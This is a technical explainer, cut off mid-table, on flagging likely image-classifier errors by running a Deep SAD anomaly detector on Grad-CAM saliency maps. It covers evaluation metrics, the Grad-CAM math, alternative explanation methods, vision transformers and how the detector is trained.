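# Detecting likely misclassifications by anomaly detection on saliency explanations of image classifiers

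## What the method does and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most are neural networks trained on labeled pictures, and all of them misclassify some new pictures. Anomaly detection on explanation maps helps choose which new pictures a person should check. For each prediction, software computes an explanation map, which shows the image regions that supported the prediction. A second model compares this map with the maps of earlier correct predictions, and pictures with unusual maps go to a human reviewer.

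The method comes from power-line inspection, where drones photograph insulators, the stacks of shells that hold a live cable and keep current from leaking to the tower. A classifier labels each shell as healthy, broken or flashover (scarred by an electrical arc).

Each prediction comes with its own saliency map, so a large image collection produces a large number of maps. In *Automated Processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence Outputs in Deep Learning Models*, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) worked with a public collection of 17,104 shell images. Hospitals can have many more predictions to check. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran two classifiers on 25,554 chest radiographs, with up to twelve possible findings on each, which came to 303,768 decisions per classifier. An expert can learn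 something from a few dozen maps, but no inspection team will read one per image, so the method uses software to screen the maps and gives people only the unusual ones.

### Classifiers, errors and shortcuts

The network outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is normally the prediction. A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the true label. In one case from the insulator study, the classifier classified a healthy shell as flashover in a badly framed image where sunlight reflected off the shell.

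Confidence means a score that comes from the classifier's own output, such as the probability of its top class or the distance of its score from the decision threshold. It takes almost no computation, so it is the obvious alternative to any check based on saliency maps. However, it gives no sign of many errors. Chapagai and colleagues note that when chest classifiers are used at new hospitals, a wrong output can look just as confident as a right one.

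A classifier can also reach the right answer through a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task intends. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because position and shape both predict the label there. The failure appears only under distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on.

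### Explanation maps

An explanation map is an array of numbers showing how much each region of an image supported the classifier's decision. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), builds the map from a late layer of the network. In their example photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" highlights only the cat, and the map for "boxer" highlights the dog. A map therefore depends on both the image and the chosen class. The insulator system always uses the predicted class.

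Such a map shows where the evidence is and little more. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the coarse map makes the cat easy to locate but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other kind.

### Anomaly detection

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", such as a dog among cats. In their formal definition, the anomalies are the points where *p*(*x*) ≤ τ. Here *p*(*x*) is the density of normal observations, and τ is a threshold low enough that the density at a normal observation is seldom below it.

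The density *p* is unknown for data such as photographs of cats, so a model has to estimate it, or at least the boundary of the region where it is high, from examples. Many detectors return an anomaly score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score is a number that rises as the observation becomes less like the normal ones, such as −log *p*(*x*). The user separately chooses the threshold above which an observation counts as an anomaly, and can change it without retraining the detector.

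An unsupervised detector learns from unlabelled examples and assumes that most of them are normal. These might be a thousand unsorted photographs, nearly all of cats. A semi-supervised detector also gets a few labelled examples. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that the literature uses "semi-supervised" in two ways. Many methods with that name use labels only for normal examples, while the more general kind also learns from labelled anomalies, such as a handful of photographs marked as dogs. The insulator work uses the general kind, with the maps of known misclassifications as its labelled anomalies.

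An ordinary classifier trained on the two groups could miss new kinds of anomaly, because anomalies need not resemble one another. A cat-versus-dog classifier has to label a horse as one or the other, whereas a detector that has learned a narrow description of cats can reject it. Misclassifications are just as varied, since glare, a bad crop and an odd colour can each mislead a network in a different way. Deep SAD, the detector from that 2019 paper, therefore pulls normal examples towards a central point and pushes known anomalies away from it in any direction. It uses the distance from the centre as the anomaly score.

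### The three parts of the system

Floreale and colleagues use these parts in sequence. The classifier takes an image and predicts a class. An explanation method then computes an explanation map from the image, the classifier and the predicted class. The explanation detector gives the map an anomaly score and compares it with a threshold for that class. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector flags the image, and a maintenance operator examines the image and its explanation map and corrects the label if necessary.

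The method leaves the classifier unchanged, so an operator can add the explanation method and the anomaly detector to a system already in service. The operator can also use a different explanation method or detector.

In this method, a saliency map is normal if it resembles the maps of other images that the classifier correctly assigned to the same class. The detector has no separate information about where damage appears on an insulator or what a sensible map would look like. If the classifier often reaches right answers through a shortcut, maps that highlight the shortcut will count as normal.

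The idea took about six years to reach this form. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined maps and found that one classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. They judged that expert inspection of single heatmaps "does not scale well", so they grouped similar maps for people to examine. This gives an overview of a dataset but does not assess each new image. In *Exploiting Explanations to Detect Misclassifications of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a two-page conference paper, Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues replaced the clustering with an anomaly detector and reported results for one classifier and one class, broken shells. A longer study by Floreale and colleagues, published in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2025, added a second classifier,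 the flashover class and a comparison with an existing automatic check on maps.

### Four cases and one assumption

A prediction can be right or wrong, and its saliency map can be usual or unusual, which gives four cases. Floreale and colleagues show all four among shells that one of their classifiers labeled as flashover.

- **Right, with a usual map.** The shell has flashover damage and the map covers the damaged patch. The image passes, as it should.
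- **Wrong, with an unusual map.** Misleading colours on a healthy shell draw the classifier into calling it flashover, and the map looks unlike those of real flashover. The system flags the image and the operator corrects it.
- **Right, with an unusual map.** Glare hides most of the damage on one shell, and the map sits on the ID tag printed on it: a correct answer by way of a shortcut. On another shell the map covers nearly the whole image and fails to pick out the damage.
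- **Wrong, with a usual map.** A healthy shell, in an image of only 133 by 133 pixels, carries a stain that resembles flashover. The map covers the stain just as it would cover real damage, and the image passes.

The method can catch wrong predictions with unusual maps, but it will also send correct predictions with unusual maps to the operator. Reviewing those correct predictions changes no labels, though a developer would want to know about the ID tag. The method misses wrong predictions with usual maps because the detector works from the map and can't distinguish them from correct predictions. A lower threshold would flag some of them, but also many correct predictions.

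The method's usefulness therefore depends on the assumption that wrong predictions tend to have unusual saliency maps. This assumption has two parts, and either can be false.

The maps of correct predictions must first be fairly alike. Ruff and colleagues describe the general requirement that normal data occupy a small region, and warn that normal cases in biomedical data often differ from each other as much as from the anomalies. Maps can vary in the same way. In the ship photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, the strongest evidence was sometimes the wheelhouse, sometimes the sails and sometimes the bow. Insulator shells probably suit the method better, since each image shows one shell and little else.

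For the method to work, the maps of wrong predictions must differ from that pattern. In one test fold of the insulator study they often did, and the share of errors rose with the anomaly score. But when Selvaraju and colleagues examined the mistakes of a well-known network, they found that predictions which seemed unreasonable often had reasonable maps, partly because some of the pictures were ambiguous. They also trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using search-engine images in which most doctors were men and most nurses were women. Its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it labeled several female doctors as nurses. A detector trained on that network's correct predictions would presumably have treated a map over the face as normal and missed those errors.

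The chest radiograph study has the most direct evidence on this assumption. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and found that false positives usually scored as well as true positives. They explain that a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive. They tested one hand-made summary of the maps and no trained detector, so the result does not settle what a detector could find in the full map. It does suggest that the assumption is safest for errors caused by glare, background or framing, which leave evidence in odd places, whereas errors caused by a lookalike in the right place mostly do not.

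### Measuring how well it works

The usual measures are calculated by counting the four cases. In an invented example, suppose a classifier labels 100 shells as broken and the explanation detector flags 15 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Prediction right | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are misclassified, here 9 of 15, or 60%. Recall is the share of all misclassifications that the detector flags, here 9 of 20, or 45%. A flagged image counts as a false alarm if the classifier's answer is correct but rests on a shortcut, even if finding the shortcut was useful.

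F1 combines the two into a single number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the counts above it is 0.51. The formula belongs to a family with a weight β:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and smaller values give more weight to precision. At β = 0.1, the value used in the insulator study, the example scores 0.60, which is almost equal to its precision.

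Precision is meaningful only relative to the error rate, the share of the predictions under study that are wrong. The error rate in the table is 20%, so an operator who pulled 15 shells at random would expect to find 3 errors. The detector found 9, three times as many, which is a precision of 60%. In the chest radiograph study, between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were wrong, depending on the hospital and the classifier. At 66%, a detector with 60% precision would do worse than picking cases at random.

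All these figures change with the threshold, but failure-detection AUROC does not, because it measures only how well a score ranks predictions. It is the probability that the score ranks a random correct prediction as safer than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For an anomaly score, a lower value means a safer prediction. Suppose three correct predictions have anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 1.2. The wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible correct-wrong pairs, all except 0.9 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that the score tends to rank errors as safer than correct predictions.

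This measure needs no threshold, so it can be used to compare an anomaly score with the classifier's confidence on the same predictions. It does not measure how many images a person would have to review, so precision, recall and the number of flagged images are still needed.

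## Computing explanation maps a detector can use

The explanation detector works from the map alone, so it can't use anything that the explanation method discards. The insulator system and most of the chest radiograph study use Grad-CAM, which takes a fraction of a second per image but reduces each decision to a coarse grid of positive numbers.

### Grad-CAM step by step

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the previous layer, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in later layers respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. The final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per class.

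Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one layer into a single map for one class. Aₖ(u, v) is the value of feature map k at position (u, v), H and W are the height and width of the feature maps, and y is the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

The software runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps. It then works backwards from y to find the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(u, v), the rate at which the class score would change if that one value rose slightly. The average of these gradients over all positions is the weight of feature map k:

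αₖ = (1/HW) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u, v), summed over all positions (u, v)

A positive weight means that more of pattern k would raise the class score for this image. The software adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces every negative result with zero:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes in the image. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values.

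### Why the target is the predicted class

The insulator system computes the map for the predicted class. There is little alternative because the true class is unknown in deployment, and the detector has to assess the evidence for the predicted class.

True labels are available during training, but computing maps for them would, for misclassified images, train the detector on a kind of map that it never receives in use. If the classifier labels a healthy shell as flashover, for example, a map for "healthy" would show the evidence for a class that the classifier did not predict.

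The chest classifiers need an extra rule because one finding can cover two of their classes, as "lesion" covers mass and nodule. Chapagai and colleagues compute the map for whichever class has the higher score relative to its threshold. These classifiers have no class for "finding absent", so even when they predict that a finding is absent, the map shows the evidence for its presence.

A map for the predicted class doesn't show how close the second-ranked class was. If flashover scores only slightly higher than healthy, the flashover map can look ordinary, while the classifier's probabilities would show the near tie.

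### The choice of layer and the size of the grid

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing maps from the last convolutional layer. It is deep enough to respond to parts of objects and still preserves information about position, unlike the fully connected layers after it, in which every output depends on every input. Their maps from shallower layers separated the classes much less well. Floreale and colleagues follow this recommendation.

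The drawback is low resolution. By its last convolutional layer, a typical classifier has shrunk the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, a factor known as the stride. A 256-pixel insulator image therefore gives an 8 by 8 grid, or 64 numbers, and interpolating these to 65,536 pixels adds no information. The chest study's convolutional network turns a 320-pixel radiograph into a 10 by 10 grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) shows that maps from three networks with 7 by 7 grids contain visible square blocks whose edges coincide with the grid cells.

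An 8 by 8 grid can show that the evidence has moved from a damaged patch to an ID tag on the other side of the shell. It can't show the outline of a stain, so it gives a detector little help when a stain sits where damage would normally be. The problem is worse for small images. The insulator system pads its images with black to reach 256 pixels, and if the padding leaves a 133-pixel crop at its original size, the shell covers only about four cells by four.

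### How the map relates to the class score

Many classifiers end in two simple operations. Global average pooling replaces each final feature map by its average, and a single linear layer adds up the averages with fixed weights wₖ and a constant b, called the bias:

y = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u, v)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the network could equally well combine the feature maps first and average afterwards. The combined map is M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v), the class activation map, which is older than Grad-CAM. Its average is y − b, and its sum is therefore

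Σ M(u, v) = HW × (y − b)

For example, if two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid are A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weights 1 and 0.5, the class activation map is [[4, 0], [0, 1]], which sums to 5. The feature maps have averages of 1 and 0.5, so the score minus the bias is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Multiplying this by the four grid positions gives 5, the sum of the class activation map.

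Grad-CAM gives almost the same map on such a network. Each value Aₖ(u, v) affects the score only through the average, so its gradient is wₖ/HW at every position, and αₖ is also wₖ/HW. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map with negative values set to zero and the rest divided by HW, here [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]]. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two methods on eight radiographs. After they multiplied the Grad-CAM maps by HW, the maps differed by at most 0.0000153, while the highest map value was 31.25.

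They conclude that on these networks the map spatially rearranges evidence that the score already summarises. Both come from the same feature maps and weights, so the map isn't independent evidence about the decision. The arrangement can still add information, since two images can have the same score and quite different maps.

The identity holds only for the full map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values. Adding a third feature map to the example, A₃ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] with weight −1, changes the class activation map to [[4, −2], [0, 1]]. Its sum drops to 3, and the score minus the bias drops to 0.75. But the Grad-CAM map stays the same, so a detector that receives it cannot detect that this image also contains evidence against the class.

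### What scaling removes

The values in raw maps differ in scale from image to image, so software often rescales them before display or further processing. Dividing by the largest value turns the example map into [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]]. Doubling both original feature maps changes the class activation map to [[8, 0], [0, 2]] and raises the score minus the bias from 1.25 to 2.5, but the scaled map is still [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]]. Scaling to a maximum of 1 therefore removes the overall strength of the evidence and keeps only its relative distribution across the image.

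This affects how to read a detector's results. Without scaling, a detector on a pooling network can recover something close to the class score from the map's total. It might then catch errors simply because their scores are low, which a check on confidence would do with less work. With scaling, any errors it catches must come from the pattern of the map. (The class score and confidence aren't identical when classes compete, because the top probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.)

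Min–max scaling, which Nishankar and colleagues apply to all their maps, subtracts a map's smallest value and then divides by its range. This can exaggerate small differences. A nearly uniform map such as [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.9]] becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which looks like a sharp focus on one corner. A detector would have trouble distinguishing it from a map that really was concentrated there.

A map can also be zero everywhere, if the weighted sum is negative at every position. Both kinds of scaling would then divide by zero, so the system needs a separate rule for such maps. Chapagai and colleagues treat an all-zero map as if its evidence were spread evenly over the image. A system that flags unusual maps could also reasonably send these images straight to a person.

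### Which classifiers the identity covers

The identity applies to EfficientNet-B0, one of the two insulator classifiers, because it ends in average pooling and one linear layer. It also applies to DenseNet-121, the convolutional network in the chest study, and to the widely used ResNet-50. The software must take the feature maps as they enter the pooling step. If it takes them directly from the last convolution, before the usual normalisation and activation, the sum no longer matches.

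MobileNetV3, the other insulator classifier, has a hidden layer between the pooling and the final linear layer. Floreale and colleagues kept this hidden layer, replacing only the final layer to fit their three classes. The hidden layer makes the weight of each feature map vary from image to image. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the full map sums to Σₖ gₖ × ∂y/∂gₖ, where gₖ is the average of feature map k. This sum equals y − b if the rest of the network is linear and otherwise only approximates it, so the map is closely tied to the score but doesn't give its exact value.

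Other networks have several fully connected layers at the end and no average pooling. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) lists several lung-imaging networks of this type. In these networks the gradient can differ between positions, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards the difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, warn that the resulting map may not reflect the prediction faithfully. A variant, HiResCAM, avoids the problem by multiplying each feature-map value by its own gradient. On a network that average-pools first, the gradient is the same at every position, so the two methods agree.

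### Other explanation methods

LIME and SHAP can explain a classifier without using its last feature maps. LIME divides the image into small patches of similar pixels, hides random selections of them and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches were visible, and the model's coefficients form the map. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each feature with its average contribution over all possible combinations of the others. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME also yields Shapley values if it weights the partly hidden images in a particular way, though its standard weighting does not.

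LIME and SHAP both depend on settings that Grad-CAM users don't have to choose. Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each radiograph and filled the hidden patches with zeros. The resulting black patches are unlike anything in the training data, so the patches themselves may cause part of the classifier's response. For SHAP, they used 50 other radiographs as the background for comparison and drew 100 samples per explanation.

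The main obstacle to screening is computation time. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM took 26.5 milliseconds per map on average and LIME about 1.5 seconds. Occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records the drop in score, took 11 seconds. At those speeds, computing one map for each of the chest study's 303,768 decisions would take a little over two hours with Grad-CAM and about five days with LIME. The chest study limited LIME and SHAP to at most 500 radiographs per site.

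Different methods also give different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two explanations put the features in the same order, and 0 means no relation. So a detector trained on one method's maps can't be expected to work on another's.

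Floreale and colleagues tested how much the choice of explanation method matters for error detection. They replaced Grad-CAM with CartoonX and retrained the detector. CartoonX selects a small part of an image's edges and smooth areas that is enough to preserve the classifier's output. They ran the test on shells that MobileNetV3 had classified as broken and averaged the results over five splits of the data.

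| Average over five splits | Grad-CAM | CartoonX |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent for review | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Gain in accuracy after review (percentage points) | 7.3 | 6.7 |

CartoonX has the higher average F1, but that figure is too high for its average precision and recall. Within any one split, F1 can't exceed the midpoint between precision and recall, so an average precision of 0.43 and an average recall of 0.40 allow an average F1 of at most about 0.41. The discrepancy may be because the F1 average leaves out splits in which the detector caught no errors, since F1 is then undefined. With Grad-CAM, the detector had higher precision, recall and accuracy gain, and sent fewer images for review. But the results vary too much between splits to rank the two methods, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for recall under both.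 The test does show that the system can work with a second explanation method.

The system failed on the flashover class when it used CartoonX. In the paper's example, CartoonX roughly located the damage but broke it into scattered fragments, while Grad-CAM gave one continuous region. The researchers attribute the failure to the fragments. Scattered fragments would differ from one correct prediction to the next, and a detector needs the maps of correct predictions to look alike. Grad-CAM's coarseness may be an advantage, since an 8 by 8 grid smooths out much of that variation.

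### Checking that maps depend on the classifier

Some explanation methods produce convincing maps that have little to do with the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look quite different. Sarpong and Commey's survey reports that guided backpropagation, then a popular method, failed the test. Its maps looked much the same with random weights, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the image. The survey rates Grad-CAM as a partial pass.

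If the saliency maps mainly reproduce the outlines in the image, the detector learns what normal images look like, and its anomaly score carries little information about the classifier's decision.

Grad-CAM has done well in recent randomisation tests. Chapagai and colleagues tested it on 200 radiographs. When they randomised only the final layer, the average rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the vision transformer. The correlation stayed low when they randomised the last block of layers too. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, the Grad-CAM maps of leaves faded to a nearly uniform field after randomisation.

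A map that passes depends on what the network learned, but it may not mark the evidence a person would expect, even when the prediction is right. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports on brain-tumour classifiers that were more than 94% accurate on pituitary tumours. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases, and less than 6% of the map's total value lay there. The results do not show whether the classifiers used a shortcut or the maps misplaced the evidence.

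### Maps from vision transformers

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across tokens through an operation called attention. ViT-B/16, a standard model with 16×16-pixel patches, has one additional class token that collects information from the patches, and it computes the class scores from that token alone.

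To apply Grad-CAM, the software arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each entry in their lists as a feature map. For the chest study's 320-pixel radiographs this gives a 20 by 20 grid, with four times as many cells as the convolutional network's. The last layer's output is no longer usable, because the patch tokens there have no further effect on the class score, so their gradients are zero and the map would be empty. Chapagai and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues therefore take the tokens as they enter the last attention layer. *FocusViT* (2026) criticises such adaptations for leaving out the information in all the earlier attention layers.

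Most evidence about which explanation methods work best comes from convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues tested whether it carries over by running 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings of two networks was 0.35, so a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another.

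Grad-CAM itself did well on some transformers and badly on others. The table gives its results on four of the networks. The second measure, the share of the map's total within the object's exact outline, is stricter.

| Network | Highest point inside the box | Share of map inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B (attention within local windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
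| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Chance | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The boxes are large and usually central, so a random point lands inside one 61% of the time, and the first column makes the method look better than it is. Even so, Grad-CAM works about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50 by both measures. It fails on EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute. Nishankar and colleagues found that this network's final features are spread much more evenly over the image than Swin's, so the map peaks in the wrong place.

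On chest radiographs, by contrast, Grad-CAM did worse on ViT-B/16 than on the convolutional network. Chapagai and colleagues found that the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 38% of findings with ViT-B/16, compared with 58% with the convolutional network. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline 89% of the time. The results may differ from the benchmark's because many chest findings are far smaller than the objects in everyday photographs. Because of such weaknesses, the chest study used LIME and SHAP as its reference methods for the transformer.

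Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, compared Grad-CAM on five networks that classify lung CT scans and concluded that Grad-CAM is less faithful on the vision transformer. The paper gives little support for this conclusion, because it reports no results for the three numerical measures of map quality it defines and, when discussing the example images, describes the transformer's maps as the most precise of the five.

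A detector also needs maps that stay the same when the image barely changes, or it will flag images because of noise. Nishankar and colleagues measured how far each map moved, relative to its size, under small random changes to the image. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the average was 1.94 in their main test but 0.27, about as good as ResNet-50's, in a repeat on 100 images with different software. This sevenfold difference between two implementations of the same method suggests that a detector's maps should be computed with exactly the same code in training and in deployment. Grad-CAM++, a variant with a more complicated formula for the weights, had a worse problem on one transformer, MaxViT-S, where it produced a constant, useless map for 78 of the 100 images.

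## Training a detector on the maps

Deep SAD, the explanation detector in both insulator studies, is a neural network that converts each map into a short list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the point's distance from the centre is the anomaly score. Some implementations use the squared distance, as *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) does. Squaring the distance doesn't change the order in which the maps are ranked.

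### What training minimises

Deep SAD extends Deep SVDD, a method for unlabelled data that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Deep SVDD trains a network φ to minimise the average squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖² between its outputs and a centre c. To map many different inputs close to c, the network has to rely on features they share, so an input that lacks those features usually ends up farther away.

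Deep SAD adds terms for labelled examples. If d² is the squared distance of an example from the centre and N is the number of training examples, the loss is

Loss = (1/N) × [Σ d² (unlabelled) + η Σ d² (labelled normal) + η Σ 1/d² (labelled anomalies)]

The weight η sets how much a labelled example counts relative to an unlabelled one. For anomalies, the loss uses the inverse 1/d², which shrinks with distance from the centre, so moving them outwards lowers the loss. Training also adds weight decay, a small penalty on large network weights.

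For example, suppose a training set has 95 unlabelled maps at squared distance 0.1 and 5 error maps at 0.5. The unlabelled maps contribute 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 and the error maps 5 × 1/0.5 = 10, so with η = 1 the loss is 19.5/100 = 0.195. If training moves the error maps to a squared distance of 4, their contribution falls to 1.25 and the loss to 0.1075. Setting η = 10 would multiply the error maps' contribution by ten.

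| Squared distance of the 5 error maps | Loss with η = 1 | Loss with η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 1.095 |
| 4 | 0.1075 | 0.22 |

The unlabelled maps contribute 0.095 in all four cases. With a weight of 10, the five error maps contribute more than the other 95, even after they have moved.

Subtracting d² for the anomalies would be simpler, but *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports that training diverged with this approach. Moving the five error maps from a squared distance of 4 to 400 would lower such a loss by 19.8, and moving them farther would lower it without limit. With the inverse and η = 1, the same move lowers the loss by only about 0.012, so there is little to gain from pushing distant anomalies farther. The paper also reports that a hinge loss was hard to optimise and gave worse results, and that several robust losses had scale settings that were hard to choose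 while the embedding was still changing.

### Why the anomalies need not resemble each other

The anomaly term depends on a map's distance from the centre but not its direction, so two very different error maps can lie on opposite sides of the centre and both give a low loss.

The Deep SAD paper also describes this in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in each of m dimensions has entropy (m/2)(1 + log(2πσ²)), which rises with the variance. Keeping normal examples close to the centre keeps their entropy low, while the inverse term favours high entropy for the anomalies.

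Labelled anomalies of one kind can help the network detect other kinds. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers treated one class as normal, took labelled anomalies from only one of the other nine, and tested on all nine. Without labelled anomalies, the average AUROC (the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example) was 0.61. It rose to 0.73 when labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training set and to 0.78 when they made up 5%.

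Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found a larger effect in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*. They cut photographs into blocks, shuffled the blocks and used the results as labelled anomalies to train a detector. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a different kind of anomaly, photographs with random brush strokes, compared with 0.74 for a detector trained without labelled anomalies. However, they used other photographs with brush strokes to decide which stage of training to keep.

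The evidence is mixed, however, on how well Deep SAD handles anomalies from several classes. The original Deep SAD paper reports that detection improved as the labelled anomalies came from more classes. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) reports that Deep SAD did worse on anomalies from several classes than in its original tests. The two studies built their training sets differently, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

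### From predictions to training data

The 2025 insulator study prepares and trains the detector in this order:

1. The classifier predicts a class for each image with a known true label, and the software sorts the images by predicted class. A healthy shell that the classifier calls flashover goes into the flashover group.
2. Grad-CAM computes a map of each image for the predicted class.
3. Within each group, the software labels the maps of wrong predictions as anomalies and leaves the maps of correct predictions unlabelled.
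4. An autoencoder trains on the maps. It consists of an encoder, which compresses a map to a few numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the map from them.
5. The encoder processes the maps once, and the software fixes the centre at the average of the outputs.
6. The encoder trains further with the Deep SAD loss.

Floreale and colleagues leave the correct predictions unlabelled because some of them may rest on shortcuts. No expert has confirmed any of their maps as normal, so the labelled-normal term of the loss is empty and η applies only to the errors.

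This choice gives limited protection against shortcuts. The loss has the same form for unlabelled and labelled normal examples, so it pulls the map of every correct prediction towards the centre, whatever the map highlights. The only difference is that an unlabelled map has a weight of 1 instead of η. A rare shortcut map may still stay far from the centre because it has little in common with the others.

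In the original Deep SAD tests, unlabelled anomalies in the training set made detection considerably worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the average AUROC fell from 0.91 with a clean unlabelled set to 0.78 when 10% of it consisted of anomalies. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.78 to 0.74 with 5% anomalies. An expert could look through a sample of the correct predictions and move shortcut maps to the anomaly group before training, but this would require some of the manual work that the method is meant to save.

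Autoencoder training first teaches the encoder to keep each map's main features, because the decoder needs them to rebuild the map. Different maps therefore have different embeddings before the Deep SAD loss pulls the embeddings of normal maps together. If training began with that loss alone, the network could bring the embeddings together by discarding information about the maps.

The centre then stays fixed. The original Deep SAD procedure computes it as an average that excludes the labelled anomalies, whereas Floreale and colleagues describe an average over the whole training set. The two averages should differ little when errors make up only a few percent of the maps.

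### One detector per class

Floreale and colleagues train a separate detector for each predicted class because the maps of correct predictions often cluster by class. A map for a broken shell should highlight a missing piece, and a map for flashover should highlight a scar. A single detector would have to bring both kinds of map close to one centre, and could then accept a map that is typical of a class other than the predicted one.

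The drawback is that each detector has fewer training examples. The insulator collection contains 13,336 healthy shells but only 2,564 with flashover damage and 1,204 broken ones, and each detector trains only on the errors within its own group.

The study trained four detectors, one for each combination of the two classifiers and the two fault classes. It trained none for shells that a classifier labelled healthy, so the system as tested could correct false alarms about damage but could not find damage in those shells. This gap matters because EfficientNet-B0 mislabelled about 26% of the flashover shells and 18% of the broken ones. A detector for the healthy class might be harder to train, since a healthy shell has no damaged patch for the maps to highlight consistently.

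### The settings

The encoder is VGG16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Floreale and colleagues changed its last layer to output an embedding of 10 numbers. They kept it small to limit overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training maps that don't recur in new ones.

They also point out that Deep SAD had proved robust to the size of the embedding. But the original tests covered only sizes from 16 to 512, and performance rose with size before levelling off, so those tests give little support for a size of 10. Reducing the output of a standard VGG16 from 1,000 numbers to 10 also removes only about 3% of its roughly 138 million weights, which leaves a very large network for an 8 by 8 Grad-CAM map.

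Some settings differed between the four detectors. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training changes the weights.

| Classifier and predicted class | Learning rate | Anomaly weight η | Weight decay | Maps per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
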